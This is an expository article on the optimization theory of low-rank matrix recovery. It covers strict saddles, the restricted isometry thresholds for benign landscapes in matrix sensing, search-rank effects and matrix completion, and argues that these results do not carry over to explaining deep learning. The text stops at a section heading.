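# Benign loss landscapes in low-rank matrix recovery, and why they do not explain deep learning

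## Benign landscapes and the argument from them to deep learning

A machine-learning model's loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits its data, and its loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters that training adjusts. A landscape is benign if every local minimum is a global minimum and every saddle point has at least one direction of downward curvature. Simple methods that follow the slope downhill can solve a problem with such a landscape, even when the loss is far from convex.

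In 2015 and 2016, several groups proved results of this kind for a family of matrix problems. Deep neural networks also have nonconvex losses, and the same downhill methods train them well, so many researchers looked for one explanation of both. *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) states the general hypothesis that all or most local minima of the losses used in practice are approximately global minima. This has been proved for several matrix problems, but extending it to deep networks is an extrapolation.

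### Critical points, minima and saddles

Gradient descent starts from parameters x₀ and repeats the step xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α∇f(xₜ). Here f is the loss, ∇f is its gradient (the vector of first derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase), and α is the step size, a small positive number. The method stops moving only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, usually shows whether a critical point is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along its eigenvectors. If they are all positive, the point is a local minimum, meaning that no nearby point has a lower loss. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the global minimum. A saddle point has points of both higher and lower loss nearby. It is a strict saddle if the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, in which case the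 loss curves downward along the matching eigenvector. At a non-strict saddle, no eigenvalue is negative, and escape depends on third-order or higher terms. Ma's example is x₁² + x₂³, which has a non-strict saddle at the origin. The loss falls as x₂ goes below zero, but the Hessian's eigenvalues at the origin are 2 and 0.

The loss (1 − vw)² is about the simplest benign landscape that is not convex. It is the loss of a linear network with one input, two weights v and w in a row, and a target of 1. Its partial derivatives, −2w(1 − vw) and −2v(1 − vw), are both zero only at the origin and where vw = 1. The points with vw = 1 form a hyperbola on which the loss is zero, so they are all global minima. At the origin the loss is 1, and the Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −2 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The loss rises from there as (1 + v²)² along v = −w, and falls as (1 − v²)² along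 v = w until it reaches zero at v = 1. So the origin is a strict saddle and every minimum is global. The loss is not convex, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have loss zero while their midpoint, the origin, has loss 1.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the sum v + w by 1 + 2α(1 − vw) and the difference v − w by 1 − 2α(1 − vw). Near the origin, the sum grows by a factor of about 1 + 2α per step while the difference shrinks. With small steps, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with v + w exactly zero. Those starting points form a line in the plane, so a random starting point has probability zero of lying on it.

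*On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) calls a landscape partially benign if every local minimum is global or every saddle is strict, but not necessarily both. Three factors are enough to produce a non-strict saddle. The loss (1 − uvw)² has one at the origin, where all its second derivatives are zero. A related defect is the bad basin, or spurious valley, a connected region of low loss that contains no global minimum and that no path can leave without the loss rising.

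### Low-rank recovery and the factored form

Low-rank recovery means finding an unknown matrix M, the ground truth, from limited observations, assuming its rank r is small. The observations may be some of the entries, as when a recommender system fills in a table of ratings, or weighted sums of the entries. Chi, Lu and Chen (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization*, contrast two approaches. Convex relaxation constrains the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, instead of the rank. It has good guarantees, but its computing time often grows at least as the cube of the matrix size. The other approach, called the factored form or Burer-Monteiro factorization, writes the candidate matrix as a product LRᵀ, where L and R have only a few columns, and runs gradient descent on L and R. With ten columns each, the factors of a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix hold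 200,000 numbers instead of 100 million. The user chooses the number of columns, called the search rank, which may differ from the true rank r.

Squared error is a convex function of the matrix itself, but not of its factors L and R. Many pairs of factors give the same matrix, since replacing L by LQ and R by R(Q⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product LRᵀ unchanged for any invertible Q. In particular, if (L, R) minimizes the error, so does (−L, −R), but their midpoint gives the zero matrix, which in general fits badly. The minimizers of a convex function form a convex set, so the error cannot be convex in the factors. In *From Symmetry to Geometry*, Zhang, Qu and Wright (2020) trace the nonconvexity of a class of problems to symmetries like these. In the well-behaved cases, the only local minima are symmetric copies of the ground truth, and the other critical points have negative curvature in directions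 that break the symmetry. They add that proofs exist only for specific problems under restrictive hypotheses, and that symmetric problems with bad landscapes are easy to construct.

Ma proves the rank-1 case with M fully observed as follows. Let M be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and consider minimizing ¼‖M − xxᵀ‖² over vectors x, where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The gradient, ‖x‖²x − Mx, is zero only at x = 0 and at eigenvectors of M whose squared length equals their eigenvalue. Suppose x is such an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue λ below the largest eigenvalue λ₁, and let v₁ be a unit eigenvector for λ₁. The Hessian is 2xxᵀ − M + ‖x‖²I, and x is orthogonal to v₁, so the curvature in the direction v₁ is λ − λ₁, which is negative. At x = 0, the curvature in that direction is −λ₁. Every critical point other than a top eigenvector is therefore a strict saddle, and the top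 eigenvectors are the global minima. When M is only partly observed, the proofs need further conditions, such as the restricted isometry property, under which the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

### Why gradient descent avoids strict saddles

A landscape without spurious minima still has saddles, and gradient descent can converge to one from some starting points. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. They assume that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and that its gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that the gradients at two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. They also assume a constant step size below 1/L and a starting point drawn from a distribution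 with a density.

The proof extends the calculation for (1 − vw)². Close to a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector by roughly 1 − αλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is negative, this factor exceeds 1, so the displacement in that direction grows unless it starts at one particular value. For curved losses, the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems shows that the nearby points from which gradient descent stays near the saddle lie on a surface of lower dimension, which has volume zero. Distant starting points can also reach this surface later. But with step sizes below 1/L, the map from one iterate to the next is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the set of points that reach the surface after k steps has volume zero, and so does the union of these sets over all k.

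As stated, this theorem does not cover the matrix losses. Even (1 − vw)² has second derivatives, 2v² and 2w², that grow without limit, so no global L exists. Lee and colleagues also needed the saddles to be at most countable in number to rule out all of them at once, but a factored loss with several columns can have whole continua of saddles, because rotating the factors turns one into another. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, dropped the condition on the number of saddles and required the Lipschitz condition only on an open convex region that gradient descent never leaves. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, removed the Lipschitz condition altogether. They showed that for any twice continuously differentiable loss and almost every constant step size, the starting points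 that lead to strict saddles have volume zero. They also showed that "almost" is necessary by constructing a smooth loss on the plane for which a step size of exactly 1 sends every point outside a disk of radius 2 directly onto a strict saddle.

Even this strongest version of the theorem does not guarantee that the iterates converge, and it does not extend to non-strict saddles. For example, on the loss x³, gradient descent from a small positive start with a small step size converges to the saddle at zero, although the loss falls without bound as x decreases below zero.

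A guarantee that gradient descent avoids saddles in the limit also doesn't bound how long it takes. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, showed that plain gradient descent can be extremely slow. Adding noise fixes this. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analyzed a version that runs gradient descent until the gradient is small, then moves to a random point in a small ball around the current one and continues. If the loss has not dropped by a set amount after a set number of further steps, the method stops. If the gradient is Lipschitz with constant ℓ and the Hessian is Lipschitz with constant ρ, then with high probability the method finds a point where the gradient has length at most ε and every Hessian eigenvalue is at least −√(ρε). Up to logarithmic factors, this takes ℓΔ/ε² steps,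 where Δ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The number of parameters affects the step count only through a logarithm.

If two points in the ball differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, and by more than a tiny fraction of the radius, the method escapes from at least one of them. The region where it stays stuck is therefore shaped like a thin, bent pancake, and a random jump is unlikely to land there. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the analysis to stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random samples. The bound is of order 1/ε⁴ if the sampled gradients are Lipschitz, and has an extra factor of the dimension if they are not. In both versions the algorithm adds its own noise. Lee and colleagues point out that sampling noise alone often has too little variance in some directions for guarantees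 of this type.

### The argument in five steps

Together these results suggest an argument about deep learning, which runs as follows.

1. The loss landscape is benign.
2. Gradient methods avoid strict saddles.
3. So gradient methods reach a global minimum.
4. Deep networks have a benign landscape, or nearly so.
5. So the benign landscape explains why gradient methods train deep networks.

For the matrix problems, the inference to a global minimum is sound once the conditions on the landscape are quantitative. Jin and colleagues give such conditions for the loss ½‖UUᵀ − M‖², where M has rank r, U has r columns, and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of M. At every U, at least one of three things holds: the gradient has length at least σ^(3/2)/24, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of −σ/3 or lower, or U lies within √σ/3 of a global minimum. Gradient steps make progress in the first case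 and random jumps in the second, so the method ends up in the third, where ordinary gradient descent converges quickly. Starting from U = 0, which is itself a saddle, the method takes on the order of rκ⁴ + κ log(σ/ε) steps, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of M and ε is now the accuracy of the answer. Jin and colleagues suspect that the fourth power of κ comes from their general method of proof and that a finer analysis could lower it.

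Showing that all local minima are global would not have been enough to guarantee efficient optimization. Ma notes that some functions with this property are still hard to optimize, and warns that "ignoring the strict saddle condition may lead to misleadingly strong statements."

The matrix proofs do not transfer to the claim that deep networks have such a landscape. They rely on eigenvectors and rotations, whereas a network applies a nonlinear function between its weight matrices, which, as Ma observes, destroys the useful invariance under rotation. The qualification "or nearly so" also matters. If only most local minima are good, the saddle-avoidance theorems still imply that gradient descent reaches some local minimum, but they give no reason to expect a good one, because a rare kind of minimum can attract a large share of the starting points.

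### Where the claim about deep networks came from

The idea entered deep learning from statistical physics. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) drew on a 2007 result of Bray and Dean about random Gaussian functions of many variables. At a critical point of such a function, the share of negative Hessian eigenvalues rises with the function's value, and exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. Critical points with values far above the global minimum are therefore almost always saddles, since, roughly speaking, a local minimum there would need every one of thousands of eigenvalues to be positive. Nearly all local minima have values close to the global minimum.

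A network's loss is not a random Gaussian function, so Dauphin and colleagues tested the hypothesis on small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken versions of the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. They located critical points with Newton's method, which is attracted to saddles, and found that points with higher error had more negative curvature. The experiment supports the hypothesis for very small networks and for the critical points that Newton's method happens to find. They also found a large concentration of eigenvalues near zero, which means the loss is nearly flat in many directions around those points, and concluded that saddles and their plateaus were the real obstacle to training.

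Later in 2014, in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska and colleagues connected network losses to the spherical spin glass, a physical model of many randomly interacting magnetic spins whose critical points mathematicians had already counted. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) recounts the derivation, which needs four approximations to turn the loss into a random Gaussian function on a sphere. In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues call the assumptions on the network and its data very strong. In *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), Sun says the analysis starts from a nonlinear network but in effect treats a linear one. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), later researchers stopped deriving such links and used functions like those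 of spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

The matrix theorems followed, and by early 2017 Jin and colleagues could list tensor decomposition, dictionary learning, phase retrieval, matrix sensing and matrix completion as problems in which all local minima are global. They also listed "certain classes of deep neural networks", citing Kawaguchi's 2016 theorem on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units and only multiply their weight matrices. Extending these results to real networks looked like a short step. Sun describes a neural network as an extension of matrix factorization to many factors with nonlinear functions between them. The saddle-avoidance theorems appeared in the same two years and seemed to remove the obstacle that Dauphin and colleagues had pointed to.

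The general claim has since proved false for nonlinear networks. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) reviews two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. Safran and Shamir showed in 2018 that such networks can have spurious local minima. Overparameterization, here meaning more hidden units than the target needs, turns some of these minima into saddles, but other families can persist.

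### What an explanation would have to deliver

Counterexamples alone do not refute the weaker hypothesis that real networks on real data have landscapes that are good enough. To explain training, this hypothesis would need assumptions that hold in practice, and the results above do not meet that requirement. The loss of a ReLU network is not twice continuously differentiable everywhere, because ReLU units have a kink at zero. Smooth activation functions do not fully solve the problem, since, as Sun notes, the gradient of a network's loss has no global Lipschitz constant.

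Many landscape theorems also concern the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution, while training minimizes the empirical loss, the average over a finite data set. For some smooth problems, the empirical landscape has the same good properties once there are enough data. Ma proves this for generalized linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through one fixed increasing function. It can fail when the loss has kinks. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) constructs nonsmooth problems in which the empirical loss has a spurious local minimum with probability above 0.136, however large the sample is. Sampling error adds a small kinked term near a strict saddle of the population loss. Very close to the saddle, this term outweighs the downward curvature and creates a sharp local minimum.

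An explanation would also have to show that training succeeds in a realistic number of steps, as it does in practice. A guarantee that holds only in the limit, or only after exponentially many steps, does not explain this. The polynomial bounds apply only to strict saddles, so it matters whether a network's saddles are strict and how strongly they curve downward.

Finally, an explanation has to distinguish the problems that gradient descent can solve from those it cannot. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, illustrate this with the parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones in some unknown subset of the input bits is odd or even. A network of modest size can compute parity exactly with the right weights, but gradient descent cannot learn the class of parity functions in polynomially many steps. This follows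 from a theorem of Kearns about algorithms that use the data only through averages, as gradient descent does. Furman and colleagues conclude that "any explanation which works for arbitrary targets is insufficient", because it would predict success on parity too. Deep linear networks cannot show what distinguishes the two kinds of problem, because they compute only linear functions, none of which is hard to learn in this sense.

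## Matrix sensing: how good the measurements must be

Matrix sensing means recovering a low-rank matrix from weighted sums of its entries. It has the most exact theory of the matrix problems with a proven benign landscape. A single number, δ, measures how much the measurements distort the matrix, and researchers have found the largest δ that still guarantees a benign landscape.

Let M be an unknown n × n symmetric matrix of rank r with no negative eigenvalues. Each measurement uses a known matrix Aᵢ and returns bᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, M⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. With m measurements, the factored form minimizes

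f(U) = (1/2m) Σᵢ (⟨Aᵢ, UUᵀ⟩ − bᵢ)²

over n × r matrices U. The loss is zero when UUᵀ = M.

Even a large number of measurements can leave M undetermined. If they all involve only the first half of the rows and columns, they carry no information about the rest. The restricted isometry property (RIP) excludes such cases. Measurements have RIP at rank k with constant δ if every matrix X of rank at most k satisfies

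(1 − δ)‖X‖² ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖X‖².

The middle term is the measured size of X, and ‖X‖² is its true size. The usual choice is k = 2r, because the error UUᵀ − M has rank at most 2r. Any δ below 1 then makes M the only rank-r matrix that fits the measurements, because the difference between two such matrices would have measured size zero, and by RIP it would have to be zero. Gradient descent may still fail to find M.

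Multiplying all the Aᵢ by a constant doesn't substantially change the problem, so it is often easier to use the restricted condition number, which is the largest measured size of a unit-size matrix of rank at most k divided by the smallest. When the Aᵢ are scaled to make δ as small as possible, this number equals (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), so it is 1.5 for δ = 1/5, 3 for δ = 1/2, and about 100 for δ = 0.98.

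### The fully observed case

When the measurements reveal every entry equally, δ is zero, and Ma's proof for rank 1 applies. A two-dimensional example puts numbers to it. Take M = diag(3, 1) and look for the best rank-1 fit uuᵀ, with u = (u₁, u₂). The loss ½‖uuᵀ − M‖² is

½(u₁² − 3)² + u₁²u₂² + ½(u₂² − 1)².

Its five critical points are 0 and the eigenvectors of M whose squared length equals their eigenvalue.

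| Critical point | Loss | Curvature along e₁ | Curvature along e₂ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −6 | −2 | local maximum |
| ±e₂ | 4.5 | −4 | 4 | strict saddle |
| ±√3 e₁ | 0.5 | 12 | 4 | global minimum |

At e₂, the fit matches the smaller eigenvalue and misses the larger one. Moving from there to (t, 1) changes the loss by −3t² + t² + t⁴/2. The first term lowers the loss because the fit starts to match the larger eigenvalue, and the second raises it because unwanted off-diagonal entries appear. The first is three times the size of the second, so the loss falls for small t and gradient descent can leave e₂. Partial measurements weight the two terms differently, and a spurious local minimum appears if the second becomes as large as the first.

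### From full to partial measurements

Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, gave a short proof that this cannot happen when δ is small. Let E = UUᵀ − M be the error, and write M = U\*U\*ᵀ. Rotating the columns of U\* leaves M unchanged, so choose the version of U\* closest to U, and let Δ = U − U\*. Multiplying out gives

UΔᵀ + ΔUᵀ = E + ΔΔᵀ.

The left side is the first-order change in UUᵀ when U moves along Δ. Let ⟨X, Y⟩ₘ stand for (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩⟨Aᵢ, Y⟩. Then ‖X‖ₘ² is the measured size of X, and the loss is ½‖E‖ₘ². The proof has three steps.

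1. At a critical point the loss has no slope along Δ, so ⟨E, E + ΔΔᵀ⟩ₘ = 0. Hence ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ₘ = −‖E‖ₘ².
2. The second derivative along Δ is ‖E + ΔΔᵀ‖ₘ² + 2⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ₘ. By the first step, this equals ‖ΔΔᵀ‖ₘ² − 3‖E‖ₘ².
3. For true sizes, ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² ≤ 2‖E‖². With full observation the second derivative is therefore at most −‖E‖². With RIP it is at most 2(1 + δ)‖E‖² − 3(1 − δ)‖E‖², which is −(1 − 5δ)‖E‖².

If δ is below 1/5, every critical point with a nonzero error has a direction of negative curvature, so the landscape is benign. This direction, Δ, depends on the unknown M, but the algorithm does not need to compute it, because the proof uses Δ only to show that a direction of negative curvature exists.

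For a rectangular matrix with factors L and R, Ge and colleagues reduced the problem to the symmetric one by stacking L on top of R. Their version needs δ = 1/20 and an extra term in the loss, ⅛‖LᵀL − RᵀR‖², which keeps the norms of the two factors equal.

### The theorem of 2016

Bhojanapalli, Neyshabur and Srebro (2016) introduced the bound of 1/5 in *Global Optimality of Local Search for Low Rank Matrix Recovery*. They proved that if the measurements are exact and have RIP at rank 2r with δ < 1/5, every local minimum satisfies UUᵀ = M. For δ < 1/10, they also proved that when the loss is the mean squared error, the Hessian at every critical point that is not a local minimum has an eigenvalue no higher than −4/5 times the r-th largest eigenvalue of M. Gradient descent with added noise, started from a random point, then comes within any chosen distance of a global minimum in polynomially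 many steps, with high probability.

Random measurements meet the condition. If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent Gaussians, on the order of nr/δ² measurements are enough for RIP to hold with high probability. For a fixed δ this is of order nr, which is roughly the number of free parameters in M, so no method could reduce it by more than a constant factor. The best earlier RIP conditions at rank 2r for nonconvex methods required δ to shrink like 1/r, which raised the number of Gaussian measurements to order nr³.

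The theorem extends to noisy measurements. Suppose δ < 1/10 and each measurement carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise can create several local minima, but with probability at least 1 − 10/n², every local minimum gives a matrix within 20σ√(log n / m) of M. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved a similar bound for matrices that are only approximately of rank r, under the stricter condition δ < 1/100.

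They also ran gradient descent on 100 × 100 matrices with Gaussian measurements, starting either from random points or from points computed by a singular value decomposition. Both methods began to succeed at about m = 2nr, with no significant difference. This is what one would expect if there were no spurious minima, but it would also happen if spurious minima existed but gradient descent rarely reached them.

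### Measurements that create traps

Requiring a condition number below 1.5 is very strict. Zhang, Sojoudi and colleagues (2018) found in *How Much Restricted Isometry is Needed In Nonconvex Matrix Recovery?* that no better proof could relax this requirement to allow every δ below 1.

They fixed a ground truth zzᵀ and a wrong answer x, then looked for measurements that would trap an algorithm at x. An algorithm can get trapped there if the gradient at x is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, which makes x a local minimum or a non-strict saddle. Both conditions are linear in the matrix that defines the measured inner product ⟨·,·⟩ₘ. Finding the best-conditioned measurements that satisfy them is therefore a convex problem, which standard software can solve.

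For rank 1, they found a formula for the solution and showed that for any nonzero x and z that do not lie on one line, some measurements with δ < 1 make x a strict local minimum. They therefore call spurious minima "ubiquitous". But the measurements are built specially for each pair x and z, so the theorem does not show that most sets of measurements have spurious minima.

Their simplest instance has M = diag(1, 0) and three measurements: √2·M₁₁ + M₂₂/√2, √6·M₁₂ and √(3/2)·M₂₂. The condition number is 3, so δ = 1/2. Three linear equations would give M at once. The factored loss, without the factor 1/2m, is

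2(1 − u₁²)² + 8u₁²u₂² − 2u₂² + 2u₂⁴.

The loss is zero at (±1, 0), but at (0, 1/√2) it is 3/2, the gradient is zero and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and 8. Moving from there to (t, 1/√2) lowers the loss by 3t² through the first measurement and raises it by 3t² through the second, so the increase now cancels the decrease.

This point is a non-strict saddle, although Zhang and colleagues call it a spurious local minimum. Along the curve u₂² = ½ − 2u₁², the loss is 3/2 − 6u₁⁴, so it falls as u₁ moves away from zero, but only at fourth order and therefore very slowly at first.

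Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) still often gets stuck at this saddle point. In 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps each, from random Gaussian starting points, 87,947 reached the ground truth and the other 12.1% failed. Because the point is a saddle, the failed runs might have escaped with more steps.

Two larger instances used 12 × 12 matrices and 1,000 randomly started runs each. In the first, which had rank 1 and δ = 1/2, 59 runs failed. The second had rank 2, δ of about 0.97, a condition number about 25 times higher, and a spurious minimum built in, yet all 1,000 runs recovered M to within 1%. Runs started at the spurious minimum stayed there, but no randomly started run ended there.

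Most of the other instances that Zhang and colleagues generated behaved like the second one, even with condition numbers around 10,000. So δ is a poor guide to how often SGD fails on a given instance. The success of SGD on a matrix problem also doesn't prove that the landscape is benign, and neither does its success in deep learning.

### The exact limit

The 2018 results left open the values of δ between 1/5, where the guarantee held, and 1/2, where it failed. Long random searches for a trap with δ below 1/2 found none. Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei (2019), in *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima*, then proved that for rank 1 the landscape is benign for every ground truth and every set of measurements when δ < 1/2, and that for any δ ≥ 1/2 some set of measurements has a trap.

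The proof computes the smallest δ at which any trap can exist. For fixed x and z, this is again a convex problem, and its answer is exact even though checking RIP for given measurements is NP-hard. This is possible because only matrices built from x and z matter, and these all have low rank, so RIP reduces to an ordinary condition number on a small space. For rank 1, this leaves only the relative length of x and z and the angle between them to optimize, which can be done by hand.

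*Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime* (Zhang, 2021) extended the result to every rank. RIP at rank 2r with δ < 1/2 is necessary and sufficient when the true rank is known only to be at most r.

The limit also explains why the trap in the two-dimensional instance is a saddle. A slight change to the loss does not remove a strict local minimum. If there were a spurious one at δ = 1/2, moving the measurements slightly toward full observation would bring δ below 1/2 while the loss still had a spurious minimum, contradicting the theorem. When δ is above 1/2, spurious local minima do occur.

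### Raising the search rank

In practice the true rank, written r\* from here on, is often unknown, and users choose a search rank r that is safely larger. The problem is then overparameterized, in the sense that U has more columns than M requires. Zhang proved that this can help. If the measurements have RIP at rank r + r\*, the landscape has no traps as long as

δ < 1/(1 + √(r\*/r)),

which is the same as a condition number below 1 + 2√(r/r\*). With r = r\* this gives the familiar 1/2 and 3. With a search rank four times the true rank it gives 2/3 and 5.

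In the two-dimensional instance, an extra column turns the trap at (0, 1/√2) into a strict saddle. If we give U a second column (t, 0), UUᵀ becomes diag(t², ½) and the loss becomes 3/2 − 3t² + 2t⁴. The decrease of 3t² is the same as before, but the new column adds to the first diagonal entry without creating off-diagonal entries, so nothing cancels it. Zhang tested a 4 × 4 version in which δ is 1/2 at every search rank from 1 to 3. SGD failed in 11 of 100 runs with search rank 1 and never failed with search rank 2.

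However, RIP must now hold for matrices of higher rank, and δ never decreases as the rank increases. In 2021 it was unclear how much this mattered. McRae and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO*, proved the same threshold for rectangular matrices, without the extra balancing term. They also showed that RIP at any rank lower than r + r\* is not enough, and that raising the search rank can create spurious minima where there were none.

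Their measurements preserve the size of every matrix, except that they shrink errors along one matrix G. Half of G's squared weight lies on the ground truth, and the other half is spread evenly over several other directions. A low-rank error can overlap with G only in part, so the measurements distort it mildly, but an error of higher rank can line up with G completely. The table shows one case, with a rank-1 ground truth, a G that spreads over four other directions, and a condition number of 6 over all matrices.

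| Search rank r | Condition number at rank r + 1 | Limit, 1 + 2√r | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.09 | 3 | benign |
| 2 | 2.67 | 3.83 | benign |
| 3 | 3.69 | 4.46 | benign |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | spurious local minimum |

In this example, choosing a search rank of 4 as a precaution introduces a spurious minimum that is absent when the search rank equals the true rank. Versions of this construction exist with δ at rank 2r\* arbitrarily close to zero, but the spurious minimum then appears only at a much higher search rank.

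Such measurements are artificial, but McRae and Zhang saw something similar with random ones. They took 475 Gaussian measurements of 50 × 51 matrices of rank 2 and averaged over 50 random draws. The landscape looked benign at search rank 2, but spurious minima appeared at slightly higher search ranks and disappeared at still higher ones. McRae and Zhang do not explain this pattern. Once the search rank reaches the size of the matrix, no measurements produce spurious minima, but the factored form then has at least as many variables as the matrix itself.

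### Do practical measurements qualify?

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2018 that arguments from RIP apply only to "a narrow set of nearly-isotropic instances", meaning measurements that treat all directions almost equally. According to them, measurements in real applications have condition numbers between 100 and 10,000. If that is right, the theorem explains almost none of the practical success of the factored form, and the landscape argument is already weak for matrix sensing, before it is extended to neural networks.

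The paper gives no data for that range, which would be hard to check because computing δ is NP-hard. But the range would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 30 for typical applications to fall below the limit of 3. The limit is exact for any argument that uses δ alone, so a cleverer proof of that kind can't raise it. A higher search rank doesn't solve the problem either, because allowing a condition number of 100 would require a search rank about 2,450 times the true rank, and RIP would have to hold at that rank too.

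Even with Gaussian measurements, the theorem does not cover every case where gradient descent succeeds. In the 2016 experiment, gradient descent began to succeed at about m = 2nr. Take a unit-size matrix of rank 2r that matches one of the Aᵢ as closely as possible. For large n, its squared product with that Aᵢ is about 4nr, which adds 4nr/m = 2 to its measured size. The other measurements add about 1, for a total of about 3, while a typical matrix has a measured size of 1. The condition number is therefore at least about 3, and it is higher still because some matrices have a measured size below 1, so the guarantee starts only at some larger multiple of nr.

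When the user can choose the measurements and take enough of them at random, the theorem applies in full and explains why recovery succeeds from any starting point. The limit of 1/2 is a worst case over all measurements and all ground truths, so a problem that exceeds it loses the guarantee but may still have a benign landscape.

Convex relaxation faces a similar limit. According to McRae and Zhang, its exact threshold at rank 2r\* is δ < 1/√2, a condition number of about 5.8. That is better than 3 but far below 100, so part of the problem comes from using RIP to judge the measurements, not from the nonconvex method. However, given n(n + 1)/2 independent exact measurements, the convex method always recovers M, while the factored form can still fail, as it did in the two-dimensional instance.

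A weaker guarantee holds at high δ. For rank 1, Zhang and colleagues proved in 2019 that there are no traps within a certain distance of the ground truth, even when δ is close to 1. For δ above 0.787, any method that never increases the loss and avoids strict saddles succeeds if its starting loss is below (1 − δ)²(1 + δ) times the loss at zero. Zhang and colleagues expect that common ways of computing a starting point will often achieve this. But at a condition number of 100, the starting loss would have to be below 0.08% of the loss at zero, so most of the reduction in loss would have to happen before the descent begins.

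Other proofs concern gradient descent that starts from a very small random point and is stopped at the right moment. McRae and Zhang point out that these proofs need RIP only at a rank near r\*, however high the search rank is, so they may cover problems whose landscapes contain spurious minima. But they require δ to be much smaller than 1/2, so they do not help with badly conditioned measurements. In both cases the explanation depends on where the algorithm starts, not on the landscape as a whole.

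A landscape can be benign without RIP. In matrix completion, each measurement reveals a single entry, and RIP fails because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has measured size zero. Proofs of a benign landscape exist for this problem too, but they require an assumption about M and a change to the loss.

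## Matrix completion and robust PCA

Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix. The standard example is a table of film ratings, with a row for each user, a column for each film and only a few ratings per user. The usual model reveals each entry of an n × n matrix M with probability p, independently of the other entries and of its own value. If M is symmetric with rank r and no negative eigenvalues, the factored loss is

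f(U) = (1/2p) Σ ((UUᵀ)ᵢⱼ − Mᵢⱼ)²,

where U has r columns and the sum runs over the observed entries.

RIP fails for matrix completion if even one entry is missing, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has measured size zero (Zhang, Yalcin and colleagues, 2023, *A new complexity metric for nonconvex rank-one generalized matrix completion*).

### Incoherence

If M itself were such a matrix, no method could recover it. Incoherence excludes this case by requiring M to spread its weight over many entries. Write M = VΣVᵀ, where the r columns of V are orthonormal eigenvectors and Vᵢ is the i-th row of V. Then M is μ-incoherent if

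‖Vᵢ‖² ≤ μr/n for every i.

The squared row lengths add up to r, so their average is r/n, and μ limits how far the largest can exceed that average. The all-ones matrix has μ = 1, the lowest possible value. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is on the diagonal has μ = n. For rectangular matrices, the same condition applies to both the left and right singular vectors.

Even when M is incoherent, gradient descent may visit factors U that are not. The error UUᵀ − M can then be concentrated in unobserved entries, which the loss omits. The landscape proofs therefore change the loss as well as assuming that M is incoherent.

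### The theorem of 2016

Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, add a penalty on long rows of U,

λ Σᵢ (‖Uᵢ‖ − α)₊⁴,

where (t)₊ is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. They set α above the row lengths of the true factor, so the penalty is zero there. The fourth power keeps the second derivatives smooth enough for the theorems on escaping saddles.

Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of M. The theorem requires

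p ≥ C · max(μ⁶κ⁸r⁴, μ⁴κ²r⁶) · log²n / n

for a large constant C. With high probability, every local minimum of the penalized loss then satisfies UUᵀ = M. (In this formula, μ is the largest row length of the true factor divided by the root mean square row length, which for rank 1 is the square root of the usual μ.) A quantitative version covers points that are only nearly critical, so stochastic gradient descent finds M in polynomial time from any starting point.

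For fixed r, μ and κ, the number of observed entries grows only slightly faster than n, although M has n² entries. It grows much faster with r. If r = 10, then even in the most favorable case, where C, μ and κ all equal 1, the bound on p falls below 1 only when n reaches hundreds of millions. For smaller matrices, the theorem requires every entry.

### A proof that survives sampling

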